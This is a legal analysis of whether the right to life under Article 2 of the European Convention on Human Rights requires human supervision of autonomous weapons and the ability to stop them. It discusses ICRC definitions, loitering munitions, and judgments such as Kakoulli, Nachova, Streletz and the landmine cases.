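# Human supervision and intervention in autonomous weapons under the right to life in European human rights case law

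## Autonomous weapons and the right to life in the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty between the 46 member States of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the European Union. Article 2 protects the right to life. Soldiers, police officers and other agents of a State may use potentially lethal force only when it is "no more than absolutely necessary" for one of a few listed purposes, such as defending someone from violence. The European Court of Human Rights (the Court) closely examines the circumstances in which people used the force to decide whether a State has broken this rule.

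The Court's inquiry into whether force was necessary is hard to apply to an autonomous weapon. A person launches the weapon or switches it on, and it attacks some time later, when its sensors detect something that matches a stored description of a target. The person chose the general area and the kind of target, but not the exact time and place of the attack, and perhaps not the victim. If someone dies, it is unclear whose judgement of necessity the Court should examine, and at what point in time. One possible answer is that a person must watch the weapon while it runs and be able to stop it.

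Diplomats and lawyers have mostly discussed these weapons under humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. In *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a master's project written at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Musco Eklund (2020) argued that human rights law needs equal attention because it applies at all times, including during police work and in military operations short of armed conflict. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors humanitarian law, said in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that using autonomous weapons against people in law enforcement would likely be incompatible with the human rights rule that force be absolutely necessary and a last resort. The ICRC gave this view in one sentence and cited a United Nations briefing rather than the Court's judgments, so the view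 still has to be tested against the case law.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Discussions usually start from the ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons, given in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), as systems that select targets and apply force to them "without human intervention". Here the phrase means only that nobody has to approve the strike. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect heat, light, movement, weight or a radar signal that matches a "target profile", such as the shape and speed of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use still have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can step in. In a later edition, the ICRC (2026) states the consequence that matters most for Article 2, which is that the user cannot determine in advance who or what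 the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where.

A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to meet this definition. Landmines qualify, as do the rapid-firing guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and certain loitering munitions, which are drones with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving on a target. A missile does not qualify merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that a person has already picked. Software that advises a commander also falls outside the definition.

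Some writers find this definition too broad. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that, read literally, it covers combat dogs and even human soldiers. They also object to narrow definitions. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. A 2022 document softened the definition somewhat. The broad definition is more useful for the right to life, because a death is no less serious when the weapon is crude, and a State should not be able to avoid the question by understating what its weapon can do.

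Governments have now agreed on their own wording to describe autonomous weapons, at least for talks under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the expert group that ran those talks, already described a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The final version, which Lundgren and Wood quote, adds that the system can do so "in a way that results in loss of life". They doubt that the addition narrows the description much, since wreckage from an intercepted missile can also kill people on the ground. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the group, told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The conference ended in November with a promise of two more years of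 talks. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon; the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement leaves open whether any future rules will be legally binding. For now, European States have to work out their duties from general law, including Article 2.

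### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes a person's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (Cottier, 2023), a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, sets out the usual three positions. With a human in the loop, a person decides which particular target or group of targets to attack, and the technology helps to hit it, as with a guided missile. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Cottier reported that at least 30 countries have defensive systems of this kind, for attacks that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene.

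The line between on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons is less clear than the labels suggest. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at any moving object in a set area. The commander who turned it on can also turn it off, which makes it look like an on-the-loop weapon. The entry nevertheless classes it as out of the loop, together with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, and notes that a person's ability to monitor and react "pales in comparison to the machine". The ICRC, however, describes supervised guns of the Phalanx type as weapons whose user can cancel or suspend an attack. Both descriptions may be true of the same gun. It has an off switch, but whether anybody could have used it in the seconds available is a question of fact, which would matter more than the label to a court investigating a death.

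It therefore helps to separate supervision from intervention, which the term "on the loop" combines. Supervision means that a person receives and understands enough information about the weapon and its surroundings while it operates. Intervention means that, after the weapon is activated, a person cancels, suspends, changes or overrides an attack, or deactivates the weapon. Either can exist without the other. An operator might watch live pictures from a munition that has no abort command, or have a working abort command but not know that a family has just walked into the area.

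Supervision and intervention are both narrower than "meaningful human control", the dominant phrase in the diplomatic debate. Musco Eklund compared how governments and campaign groups used the phrase and found seven recurring elements. Supervision and the ability to intervene together form one element, and the others are control of the context in which the weapon operates, understanding of the weapon, understanding of the environment, predictability and reliability, accountability, and ethical considerations. A State can therefore claim meaningful control over a weapon that nobody can call back. Sweden has objected that requiring control "at all times" would rule out existing weapons that few people find controversial. Türkiye, also a party to the European Convention, recorded a similar reservation at the United Nations talks, stating that it does not read the agreed references to control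 and human judgement as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Musco Eklund concluded that meaningful human control was still too loosely defined to serve as the basis of any regulation, which is a good reason to ask about supervision and intervention separately.

### European weapons in service and on order

European arsenals already contain the kind of weapon that Sweden had in mind. BONUS, an artillery shell of Swedish and French design, flies to a chosen area and releases two submunitions that scan the ground. Each detonates by itself if its sensors detect an object that matches the programmed target profile, and otherwise self-destructs. As Musco Eklund describes it, there is no human control after launch. People exercise control beforehand, when they choose the area, program the profile, check the weather and calculate the trajectory.

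Newer weapons stay in the air longer. Germany is buying two loitering munitions, Helsing's HX-2 and STARK's Virtus. The HX-2 completed live-warhead trials in mid-November 2026 and the Virtus in August, but the firm orders so far cover only the qualification phase (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification*, 2026). The procurement office planned initial deliveries and troop training before the end of the year (Höller, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, 2026). STARK expects the first Virtus drones to go to the German brigade in Lithuania, in a batch it values at 275 million euros, though the German parliament's record shows a slightly smaller approval (Großwald, *STARK Says the First Virtus Deliveries Go to the German Brigade*, 2026). In Denmark, members of a regiment in Varde have become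 the first in the country's forces to finish operator training on the Virtus (hartpunkt, *Dänische Aufklärungstruppe führt Loitering-Munition-System Virtus ein*, 2026).

When Helsing presented the HX-2 in December 2024, it said that a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions. It also advertised the drone's ability to search for and engage targets without a continuous data connection. An operator in the loop must choose the target, while an operator on the loop can only stop the attack. Losing the connection makes both roles difficult, because the operator can then neither see what the drone detects nor call it off. Under the ICRC's definition, the HX-2 is an autonomous weapon if the operator sends it to search an area and attack whatever fits a profile, but not if the operator picks the target and the drone then homes in on it.

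### The text and structure of Article 2

Article 2 has two paragraphs. The first requires the law to protect everyone's right to life and forbids intentional killing, with an exception for the death penalty that later protocols have abolished for the States that accepted them. The second lists the aims for which force may result in death:

- defending any person from unlawful violence;
- making a lawful arrest, or preventing the escape of someone lawfully detained;
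- lawful action to quell a riot or insurrection.

The list of permitted aims is exhaustive. It refers to defending a *person*, from which Musco Eklund inferred that a State could not justify a killing by the need to protect the autonomous weapon itself. Even for a permitted aim, the force must be absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate, and both tests depend on the circumstances at the time. In armed conflict the Court also takes humanitarian law into account, and a State owes these duties only to people within its jurisdiction.

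The European Court of Human Rights derives three duties from this text, and its registry summarises them in the *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). A State must protect life by law, which includes having proper rules on when its agents may use weapons. It must not take life outside the permitted exceptions. It must also effectively investigate deaths that may involve a breach of either duty. This third duty is independent of the others, so a State can lose a case over a poor investigation even if nobody can show that the killing was unlawful.

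Article 2 refers to "intentional" killing but also covers unintended deaths, so a State could not avoid it by calling a strike a malfunction. In exceptional circumstances, it also protects people who survive, if the force used by its nature put their lives at serious risk. The Court reads the exceptions to the article strictly and has repeatedly said that the article must be interpreted so that its safeguards are "practical and effective".

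### How a case reaches the Court

Survivors, or the relatives of someone who has died, must usually first try the remedies that national courts and prosecutors offer. They then have four months from the final national decision to apply to the European Court of Human Rights. One State can also bring a case against another. The defendant is always a State, so the Court does not convict operators or order manufacturers to pay damages.

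The judges first decide whether an application is admissible, and most applications fail at this stage. A Chamber of seven judges hears the more significant cases that remain. It may pass a case up to the Grand Chamber, which has 17 judges, if the case raises a serious question about the meaning of the Convention or the outcome might conflict with an earlier judgment. After a Chamber judgment, either side has three months to ask for a referral, which the Grand Chamber grants only in exceptional cases.

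A judgment binds the State that was party to the case, but its reasoning has wider influence. In 1978 the Court held that its judgments serve to "elucidate, safeguard and develop" the rules of the Convention as well as to settle disputes. The Court has no strict doctrine of precedent, but in practice it follows its earlier decisions unless it has good reason to depart from them, and Grand Chamber judgments carry the most weight. It also treats the Convention as a "living instrument", interpreted in light of present-day conditions. The Court will therefore probably apply established principles to a new kind of weapon, though it remains free to add to them.

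### Reasoning from other weapons

The Court has not yet addressed weapon autonomy in a judgment. Musco Eklund found no such judgment in material up to November 2019, and Cottier wrote in January 2023 that the case law "relates to other types of weapons". The Court's own guide, updated in February 2025, has headings for military operations and the training of State agents, but none for autonomous weapons. It is harder to tell whether an application is pending, because the Court publishes the facts of a case only after asking the government to respond.

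The ICRC counts landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and the Court has decided several cases about people killed or injured by mines. But those judgments concern fences, warning signs and the conduct of States, and the Court did not consider what it means for a device to select its own victim. Musco Eklund thought that mines lack many of the features that make newer weapons difficult.

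Any requirement of supervision or intervention has to be inferred from cases about mines, automatic guns, air strikes, and soldiers and police officers with firearms. Cottier proposed that the standards for autonomous weapons should be at least as strict as those the Court already applies to other weapons. That seems right, but it does not settle which comparison to use. Musco Eklund warned that comparing autonomous weapons with ordinary weapons understates their independence, while comparing them with human agents overstates it. A rifle fires only when someone pulls the trigger, whereas a soldier can notice that a suspect has surrendered, hold fire, and later explain the decision to an investigator.

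## Absolute necessity and proportionality as judgments tied to a moment

The two central tests of Article 2, absolute necessity and strict proportionality, both concern a particular person at a particular time. A soldier who holds fire because a suspect has just surrendered is applying them.

### What the two tests require

Other articles of the Convention let a State restrict rights such as privacy and free expression when this is "necessary in a democratic society". Article 2 requires force to be "absolutely necessary", which the European Court of Human Rights describes as "a stricter and more compelling test". The Court gives weight to whether the State's agents had a less dangerous way of achieving the same aim. In *Güleç v. Turkey* (1998), security forces who had no batons, riot shields, water cannon, rubber bullets or tear gas used machine guns against a violent demonstration. Despite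 the violence, the Court found the force neither absolutely necessary nor strictly proportionate.

Strict proportionality compares the force with the aim. French police met this test in *Mendy v. France* (2018), where an officer shot dead a mentally disturbed person who was threatening a man's life with a knife. Judgments often merge this test with absolute necessity, saying that force must be absolutely necessary, "that is to say" strictly proportionate. But force can be necessary in the everyday sense and still be disproportionate. Shooting may be the only way to stop a fleeing shoplifter, for example, but the theft of a coat does not justify killing someone. The Court reaches the same result by holding that such force cannot be absolutely necessary.

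In *Tagayeva and Others v. Russia* (2017), about the school siege in Beslan, the Court tied the degree of scrutiny to how far the authorities controlled the situation. An officer surprised by an attacker gets more latitude than commanders who have days to prepare. A State that installs or launches an autonomous weapon has usually chosen the time and place, so it would probably face strict scrutiny.

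Proportionality means something different to armed forces. Under humanitarian law, a commander compares the civilian harm that an attack may cause with the military advantage it should bring, and the enemy fighter's life is not counted. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) note in *Programmed to Obey*, a law review article on autonomous weapons, that humanitarian law has no explicit rule requiring soldiers to capture enemy fighters instead of killing them. Under Article 2, the main concern is the target's own life. A commander at war may therefore attack a camp where a gunman is asleep, provided that the harm to civilians is not excessive, but a police officer in peacetime could not justify shooting the same sleeping man, because he threatens nobody at that moment.

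The difference matters for programming because a commander can often do much of the military comparison in advance, from estimates of who is likely to be near the target, while the Article 2 comparison depends on what the targeted person is doing at the time. Musco Eklund draws the same distinction between the two kinds of proportionality but does not always keep to it. To explain why Article 2 proportionality would be hard to code, she uses the example of weighing life against military advantage, which belongs to humanitarian law. She also cites Gaggioli and Kolb, who think the principle works in broadly the same way under both bodies of law, which may be right for bystanders but cannot be right for the sleeping gunman.

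### Kakoulli v. Turkey

Early on 13 October 1996 Petros Kakoulli, a retired fireman of 58, went to collect snails near a British base in Cyprus and crossed the ceasefire line into the north. A Turkish soldier on guard duty shot him dead. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Kakoulli v. Turkey* (2005) records two conflicting accounts. A relative watching from about 400 metres away said that Kakoulli put down his bucket, stood still and raised his hands before the first shot. The Turkish government said that he ran for the boundary and ignored shouts, gestures and two warning shots. It stressed that the border was tense because gunmen had shot two sentries in the same area five weeks earlier, killing one. It also pointed to a bayonet and a garrotte found in Kakoulli's boots, but his family said Turkish forces had planted them.

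The Court did not decide whether Kakoulli had carried the weapons, because they would not have justified the shooting. The soldiers had seen a middle-aged man in civilian clothes with no visible weapon. The judges held that unrest in the area "does not of itself give the soldiers the right to open fire" on people they find suspicious. Border guards must be able to "assess all parameters" and organise their actions to minimise the risk to life. The soldier who fired had told investigators that Kakoulli was about 30 metres away and walking towards the fence, and that he shot because he would not otherwise have caught him.

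The judges were struck most by the last shot, which the soldier fired several minutes after two bullets had wounded Kakoulli and put him out of action, when an arrest might have been possible. According to the pathologist whose report the Court relied on, this was the bullet that killed him, and it entered his body while he was lying or crouching. The Court considered this shot separately, and its reasoning suggests that, even if the first shots had been lawful, the last one would have needed its own justification, based on the circumstances when it was fired.

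Musco Eklund reads the case as saying that soldiers may not open fire "automatically" on people merely because they seem suspicious, and must first assess whether there is an imminent risk of death or serious harm. This is a fair summary, but "automatically" is her word, not the Court's, and the judges were not ruling on automation. They found that there was no imminent risk and that the soldiers had no reasonable basis for thinking they needed to shoot.

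### Nachova v. Bulgaria

Kuncho Angelov and Kiril Petkov, both 21, were conscripts in a Bulgarian army unit that built civilian buildings. In July 1996, while serving short prison sentences for repeated absence without leave, they walked away from a work site and hid at the home of Angelov's grandmother. Neither had a weapon or a record of violence. When four military police officers came to arrest them, the two men climbed out of a window and ran. The commander, Major G., shouted warnings, fired into the air and then to one side of them, and then shot them both with an automatic rifle as they tried to get over a fence. He said he had aimed at their feet. Both died on the way to hospital.

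In *Case of Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2005), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights stated that, in principle, officers may not use potentially lethal force to arrest someone who they know poses no threat to life or limb and is not suspected of a violent offence, even if that person escapes as a result. The judges cited the Court's earlier condemnation of shootings at the East German border and held that Article 2 had ruled out "any resort to potentially lethal force" against the two men in the case.

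Major G. had followed regulations that allowed military police to shoot any fugitive member of the armed forces who did not surrender at once after a shouted warning and a shot in the air, and the prosecutor closed the case on that basis. The Grand Chamber called this legal framework "fundamentally deficient". National law must make the use of firearms depend on a careful assessment of the circumstances, especially the offence and the threat, and these regulations did not. The Council of Europe's *Nachova and others v. Bulgaria*, a short account of the case, reports that Bulgaria later reformed its gun laws. For autonomous weapons, this part of the judgment may matter more than the shooting itself. An engineer could easily program a weapon to give a warning, fire a warning shot and then fire at the person, but following that sequence perfectly would not have made the killings lawful.

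The judgment also shows how late the relevant facts can change. The bullet that killed Petkov entered his chest, though he was supposedly running away. Nobody explained this, so the European Court of Human Rights could not rule out that he had turned at the last minute to surrender. Major G. had set his rifle to automatic fire, and the judges thought he could not have aimed it with any reasonable precision.

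### The argument for supervision and intervention

Musco Eklund used these judgments, among others, to argue that the right to life seems to call for human supervision of autonomous weapons and an ability to intervene. She spread the reasoning over her discussions of necessity, proportionality and supervision. In order, it runs as follows:

1. Force must be absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate.
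2. The assessment must hold in the circumstances that prevail when force is used.
3. People, not the weapon, must make the assessment.
4. Circumstances can change after activation.
5. Therefore, someone must be able to watch the weapon and act on what they see.

The first premise is settled law, based on the text of Article 2 and a long line of judgments, including the two above.

The case law strongly supports judging necessity and proportionality at the moment force is used, but it leaves one gap. The Court requires force to be strictly proportionate "in the circumstances", and the last shot in Kakoulli shows that a few minutes can matter. But in both cases the person who decided to fire did so at once, so the judges never had to choose between the time of the decision and the time of the shot. An autonomous weapon separates the two, and some governments, notably the United States, maintain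 that people can make the necessary legal assessments before activation. The time of the shot is the more natural reading, because Article 2 concerns the use of force and a person who surrenders after activation but before the weapon fires is no longer a threat when it does. Applying that reading to autonomous weapons would still extend what the Court has held.

The fourth premise is a matter of fact, and its importance depends on how long the weapon operates. Circumstances have little time to change while a shell scans the ground for a few seconds, but much more while a munition circles for half an hour or a gun guards a fence all winter.

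However, a supervisor may have nothing to do if the State can ensure that nobody enters the area while the weapon is active, since a change that matters to Article 2 may then be practically impossible. Musco Eklund allows for this. She writes that most right-to-life judgments "implicitly presuppose a possibility for human supervision and intervention", which is weaker than saying they require it. In her view, the two tests limit the use of weapons that select and attack targets by themselves but do not rule it out. Brehm, a scholar she cites, reads the right to life as requiring people to stay constantly and personally engaged in every individual use of force, a stricter demand than any judgment discussed here makes.

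### Whether a person has to make the assessment

The argument depends most on the third premise, which has the least authority behind it. Musco Eklund states that the people using the weapon are responsible for assessing proportionality. The claim that they must be able to make this assessment is supported by a footnote to Kakoulli that begins with "Cf.", which lawyers use for a source that supports a point only by comparison. In Kakoulli only the soldiers could have made any assessment, so the Court had no reason to say whether a machine could do it instead. The Court likewise had only human agents to consider when it stated in Nachova that law-enforcement agents "must be trained to assess" whether firing is absolutely necessary.

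Suppose an autonomous gun's cameras detect a man aiming a rifle at a child, nobody else can act in time, and the gun fires and saves the child. The wording of Article 2 favours the State here, because it permits a death that "results from the use of force which is no more than absolutely necessary" without specifying who must have judged the force necessary. One could therefore argue that the State has met the test if the force was in fact necessary.

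One possible answer is that a State cannot defend a killing just by showing that it turned out to be justified. In the Kakoulli case, the European Court of Human Rights looked at what the soldiers could reasonably have thought when they fired, and did not accept the later discovery of weapons in the victim's boots as a justification. But a bayonet in a boot is no danger to riflemen 30 metres away, so the shooting was unnecessary even with hindsight, and the Court did not have to deal with force that was necessary by luck. The answer also fits the example poorly, because the gun fired on sensor data that it had at the time and did not hit the right man by luck.

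Other duties under Article 2 strengthen the objection, because a State can breach the article even when the force it used was necessary. In *Ahmet Özkan and Others v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that soldiers who came under fire from a village had to shoot back, but found a violation because they did not check afterwards whether they had hit any civilians. Under *Nachova*, the rules on firearms must also require a careful assessment, and agents must make it with due regard for human life "as a fundamental value". A State could therefore escape blame for a shot its gun fired correctly and still have to defend the system behind that shot.

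It is an open question whether a computer can make that careful assessment. Musco Eklund warns against speaking of machines as if they reasoned like people, because a weapon's "decision" is a calculation on a numerical model of the world. The difficulty for the State is that nobody has made an assessment unless the machine's output counts as the programmers' own, and they would have made theirs long before the shot, which is a problem under the second premise. The State could reply that legislators also write rules in advance for facts they have not seen, and that a detailed enough program applies its rule to the facts of the moment. That is a good reply, but it depends on the programmers having foreseen every fact that matters.

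Shany and Shereshevsky quote Christof Heyns, a former UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, on what would follow if machines applied the law perfectly. He argued that a person who is legally free to use force may hold back, but a weapon calibrated to use all the force the law allows would not, so people whom a soldier might have spared would die. Heyns also argued that the right to life includes a right to a dignified life. Someone facing an autonomous weapon, he wrote, "is reduced to being an object that has to be destroyed", with nobody to appeal to. He therefore held that the right to life requires a person to deliberate before using a weapon, even if machines outperform people.

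Kevin Jon Heller has given the best reply to the first half of this. Soldiers also feel anger and fear, and anyone who counts the lives that compassion saves must also count the civilians whom soldiers deliberately kill for lack of it. Machines might save more lives on balance. The argument from dignity does not depend on such a count, but it has little basis in European case law. Heyns drew on a statement by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, on which both Heyns and Shany then sat, said that weapons lacking "human compassion and judgment" should not be put into use unless their use conforms with the right to life. It did not say whether they could conform. Neither body's views bind the Court, but the Court used UN principles on firearms as a standard in Kakoulli and Nachova, so it might give these statements some weight.

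Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid the problem of totals. They accept for the sake of argument that machines may follow humanitarian law better than soldiers do, but still want an operator who can intervene in the targeting decision, because the laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy fighters but never oblige them to. Their example is George Orwell's story from the Spanish Civil War about an enemy soldier who ran along a trench in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not feel like it. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that this freedom matters whatever the motive, and that it matters to both sides, because the person targeted can hope that the outcome is not yet fixed. They concede that a great reduction in suffering from using machines might outweigh the value of choice, and that their argument would be weaker if engineers one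 day built weapons that imitate restraint.

This is a serious argument about war, but it is much weaker under Article 2. Orwell's mercy mattered because the law let him kill a man who was no danger to him. Outside armed conflict, Article 2 already forbids that shot, so the European judges have mostly settled for the officer the choice that Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect. If force is absolutely necessary to save somebody's life, a guard who holds back out of pity may let another person die, so the freedom not to fire is worth less. It still has some value when officers are trying to arrest a dangerous fugitive, because they might reasonably prefer to let the person run and try again the next day.

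The third premise could still be right. A modest version, in which a State must be able to identify people who took responsibility for assessing the threat and the alternatives, fits everything the Court has said about rules and training. In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), a privacy case about stored DNA that Musco Eklund cites, the Court also held that States that pioneer new technologies bear a special responsibility for striking the right balance. The stronger version, in which a person must assess each use of force as it happens, is an inference that the Court could adopt or reject without contradicting any of these judgments.

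### A sentry gun on a peacetime border

The assessment depends heavily on the details, as a hypothetical case shows. Two European States at peace share a border, and one of them mounts a gun, a thermal camera and a loudspeaker on a tower. An officer activates the system at dusk. If anyone comes within 100 metres of the fence, the system plays a warning. If the person keeps moving, it fires into the air and then at the person. At two in the morning, the camera detects a figure running towards the fence.

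The State first needs an aim that Article 2 permits, and stopping illegal crossings is not one. The European Court of Human Rights accepts that States may use necessary force to prevent illegal entry, but not that border control excuses practices incompatible with the Convention. In *Bişar Ayhan v. Turkey* (2021), soldiers near the Iranian border fired mortars at people who were crossing illegally through a prohibited military area, killing one and wounding another, and the Court found the force disproportionate and unnecessary. The State would therefore have to argue that it was defending someone from violence or making a lawful arrest, and a running figure is not evidence of either. The gun's program also closely resembles the regulation that the Grand Chamber condemned in *Nachova*. An officer supervising the gun from a screen would also breach Article 2 by applying the same rule.

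Suppose the State rewrites the program so that the gun fires only when its camera detects a person pointing a firearm at someone. The aim is now permitted. The figure raises a rifle towards a guard, the gun fires, and the figure falls and drops the rifle. Under Kakoulli, a second burst would need a fresh justification, and there is none. But software can check the picture again before each burst and, if it does so reliably, it deals with this particular change without anyone watching. Because circumstances can change, a new check is needed, but showing that a person must carry it out requires the third premise.

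The strongest practical argument for a supervisor is that a person can find out things the camera cannot detect. The figure with the rifle may be a guard from the other side who is chasing a smuggler, which a supervisor could confirm by radio. There may also be a safer way to deal with a real intruder. In Nachova, the European Court of Human Rights noted that the officers had a jeep, that it was the middle of the day in a small village, and that they had found Angelov at the same address before. Absolute necessity depends on such alternatives, and the gun's only alternative to firing is its loudspeaker. Engineers could give the gun patrol positions and the other side's radio traffic, but they could prepare it only for possibilities they had thought of. A supervisor may also add nothing if there are only two seconds to tell a rifle from a walking stick on a grainy thermal image.

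The hardest case is one in which an unsupervised autonomous gun correctly shoots a man who was about to kill a guard. His family could complain that the State had left a lethal weapon running with nobody able to stop it. That complaint would be difficult to win, because a supervisor would have let the gun fire and the Court decides on the facts of the application before it. If the gun then shoots a farmer who runs at the fence with a stick that the software mistakes for a rifle, his family has a far stronger case, although the gun, the software and the lack of supervision are the same.

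## Automatic guns and landmines in the Court's judgments

The imaginary sentry gun had a real forerunner in the SM-70, which East Germany fixed to fences along its border with West Germany in the 1970s and early 1980s. Germans called it a *Selbstschussanlage*, an automatic-fire system, though it was a mine that sprayed metal in one direction. Stasi Mediathek's *Anschauungsskizzen zu Aufbau und Funktionsweise der Splittermine SM-70*, a set of technical drawings from the files of the East German secret police, explains the mechanism. A funnel-shaped body held an explosive charge and metal splinters, and wires under tension led to a switch in a steel tube beneath it. If something pulled a wire or released its tension, the switch closed the ignition circuit and the charge exploded, so cutting a wire would also have set it off. The devices faced into East Germany, towards people trying to leave.

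The SM-70 fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, because it struck whatever disturbed the wire without anyone approving the strike. It could not distinguish people from animals. Musco Eklund and Cottier both treat the device as simpler than the autonomous weapons they discuss. Cottier excludes automatic systems, arguing that their programming makes their action totally predictable. The SM-70's mechanism was predictable, but nobody could predict whom it would strike or when.

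### Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany

Between 1949 and 1961 about two and a half million Germans fled from East Germany to the West. In August 1961 the East German government built the Berlin Wall and reinforced the border with mines and automatic-fire systems. West German prosecutors put the number of deaths at 264, while the 13 August Working Party counted 938.

After reunification, German courts convicted three former leaders of homicide for their part in this policy. Heinz Kessler had been minister of defence, Fritz Streletz his deputy, and Egon Krenz briefly head of state. All three had sat on the National Defence Council, whose decisions led to both the devices and the orders to the border guards. The case against Kessler and Streletz concerned seven deaths. Five of the victims had set off mines, and guards shot the other two. One of the two, Michael-Horst Schmidt, was 20 and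 was climbing the Berlin Wall on a ladder when two guards shot him in the back. He bled to death without receiving first aid, and the guards were congratulated.

The three men complained to the European Court of Human Rights about their convictions. They relied mainly on Article 7 of the Convention, which forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it, and argued that East German law had allowed the killings. The judges had to decide whether the men could have foreseen, from the law in force at the time, that their acts were criminal. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the Grand Chamber unanimously rejected the men's argument.

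The remark about weapons is in paragraph 73, in the part of the judgment on East German law. The Grand Chamber considered that using mines and automatic-fire systems, "in view of their automatic and indiscriminate effect", together with categorical orders to "annihilate" people who crossed the border, flagrantly infringed the fundamental rights in East Germany's own constitution. It added that the practice breached the country's international obligations, including those under a United Nations human rights treaty.

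Article 2 came up later, because the applicants relied on its exceptions as a defence. The Grand Chamber found that the deaths were "in no sense" the result of absolutely necessary force. The border policy protected nobody from violence, served no lawful arrest and had nothing to do with a riot. The defence failed because the policy had no permitted aim, so the judges did not have to consider whether an automatic device could ever meet the necessity test. They also did not find that any State had breached Article 2. The case was against the Federal Republic, which won, and East Germany had never joined the Convention and no longer existed.

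### Whether Streletz requires an assessment of each use of force

Musco Eklund nevertheless thinks the judgment illustrates that there must be control over the "individuated use" of an autonomous weapon, meaning that people make necessity assessments and comply with them. Otherwise, she argues, the Court would probably regard the weapon's effects as automated and indiscriminate. Cottier repeats this in nearly the same words, adding that it needs particular attention when States use autonomous weapons for defence. This repetition adds little independent support. It also is not quite the Parliamentary Assembly's view, because it appears in Cottier's explanatory memorandum, while the draft resolution that the Assembly's legal committee adopted does not mention Streletz.

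The shoot-to-kill orders are the main difficulty for this reading. The guards who killed Schmidt could see a young man on a ladder and fired anyway. East Germany stopped using the devices in about 1984, but the orders remained in force until the Wall fell in 1989. Krenz argued that the council had already decided to remove the devices by the time he joined it, so he was answerable only for shootings by guards, but he lost with the others. A person's presence at the moment of firing was evidently no safeguard when that person had orders to stop every escape, and the policy was criminal even without automatic weapons.

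A better argument for Musco Eklund's reading is that the Grand Chamber condemned the devices and the orders in the same sentence. Neither a wire that sets off a charge at any touch nor an order to protect the border "at all costs" leaves room to consider the person who is about to die. East German statutes described firearms as the most extreme measure and required guards to preserve life where possible, avoid shooting at juveniles if they could, and give first aid to the wounded, none of which an SM-70 could do. On this view, the judgment anticipates the condemnation of Bulgaria's firearms rules in *Nachova*.

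Even so, the argument supports less than Musco Eklund needs. The Grand Chamber objected to an effect that was both automatic and indiscriminate, and left open whether it would object to an automatic weapon that could discriminate. Nor would an assessment have made these deaths lawful, because no honest assessment could have justified killing unarmed people who only wanted to leave. Streletz is therefore useful support for the claim that lethal force must respond to what the individual is doing, but it offers very little support for the further claim that a person must be watching when the weapon fires.

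In later cases about soldiers, unlike in *Streletz*, the European Court of Human Rights found that a State's border shootings breached Article 2. One is *Bişar Ayhan*, and another is *Affaire Karadeniz et autres c. Türkiye* (2024), in which soldiers on Turkey's border with Iran killed one man and seriously wounded another. In both cases soldiers chose when to shoot, so neither adds anything on automation.

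### Minefields near villages

The Court decided the landmine cases under Article 2, but approached them differently from shootings. It asked whether the State had done enough to protect people from a danger it knew about, not whether the explosion was an absolutely necessary use of force. Lawyers call this duty to protect a positive obligation.

In *Paşa and Erkan Erol v. Turkey* (2006), the authorities had laid anti-personnel mines near a village to protect a gendarmerie (military police) post. According to the registry of the European Court of Human Rights in its *Information Note No. 92 on the case-law of the Court* (2006), two rows of waist-high barbed wire surrounded the area, with warning signs every 20 metres, and the authorities had warned the villagers in writing and then in person. But the villagers grazed animals on this land. Erkan Erol, aged nine, went after some sheep that had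 got through the wire, and a mine blew off his leg. A Turkish court blamed the boy for entering a prohibited area and his father for negligence.

The Strasbourg judges unanimously found a violation. The authorities had mined pasture where young children regularly took their animals, and the rows of wire were too far apart to keep a child out. The judges did not hold the father's carelessness against his son, but they found that the father could not claim to be a victim himself, because he was the village mayor, had never asked for better protection and had walked into the minefield before the accident.

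The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Albekov and Others v. Russia* (2008) concerned mine explosions in a forest beside Akhkinchu-Barzoy, a Chechen village of about 1,000 people with a Russian military unit stationed nearby. On 23 October 2000 Vakhazhi Albekov went to fetch his family's cattle and did not return. Villagers found his body the next day. During the search another mine fatally injured Khasayn Minkailov. People went to look for him, and one of them, Nokha Uspanov, stepped into a dugout and lost a leg in a further explosion. The unit refused to send sappers, soldiers trained to clear mines, until the following morning. The sappers had a map of the area and used it to reach Minkailov, who had died by then.

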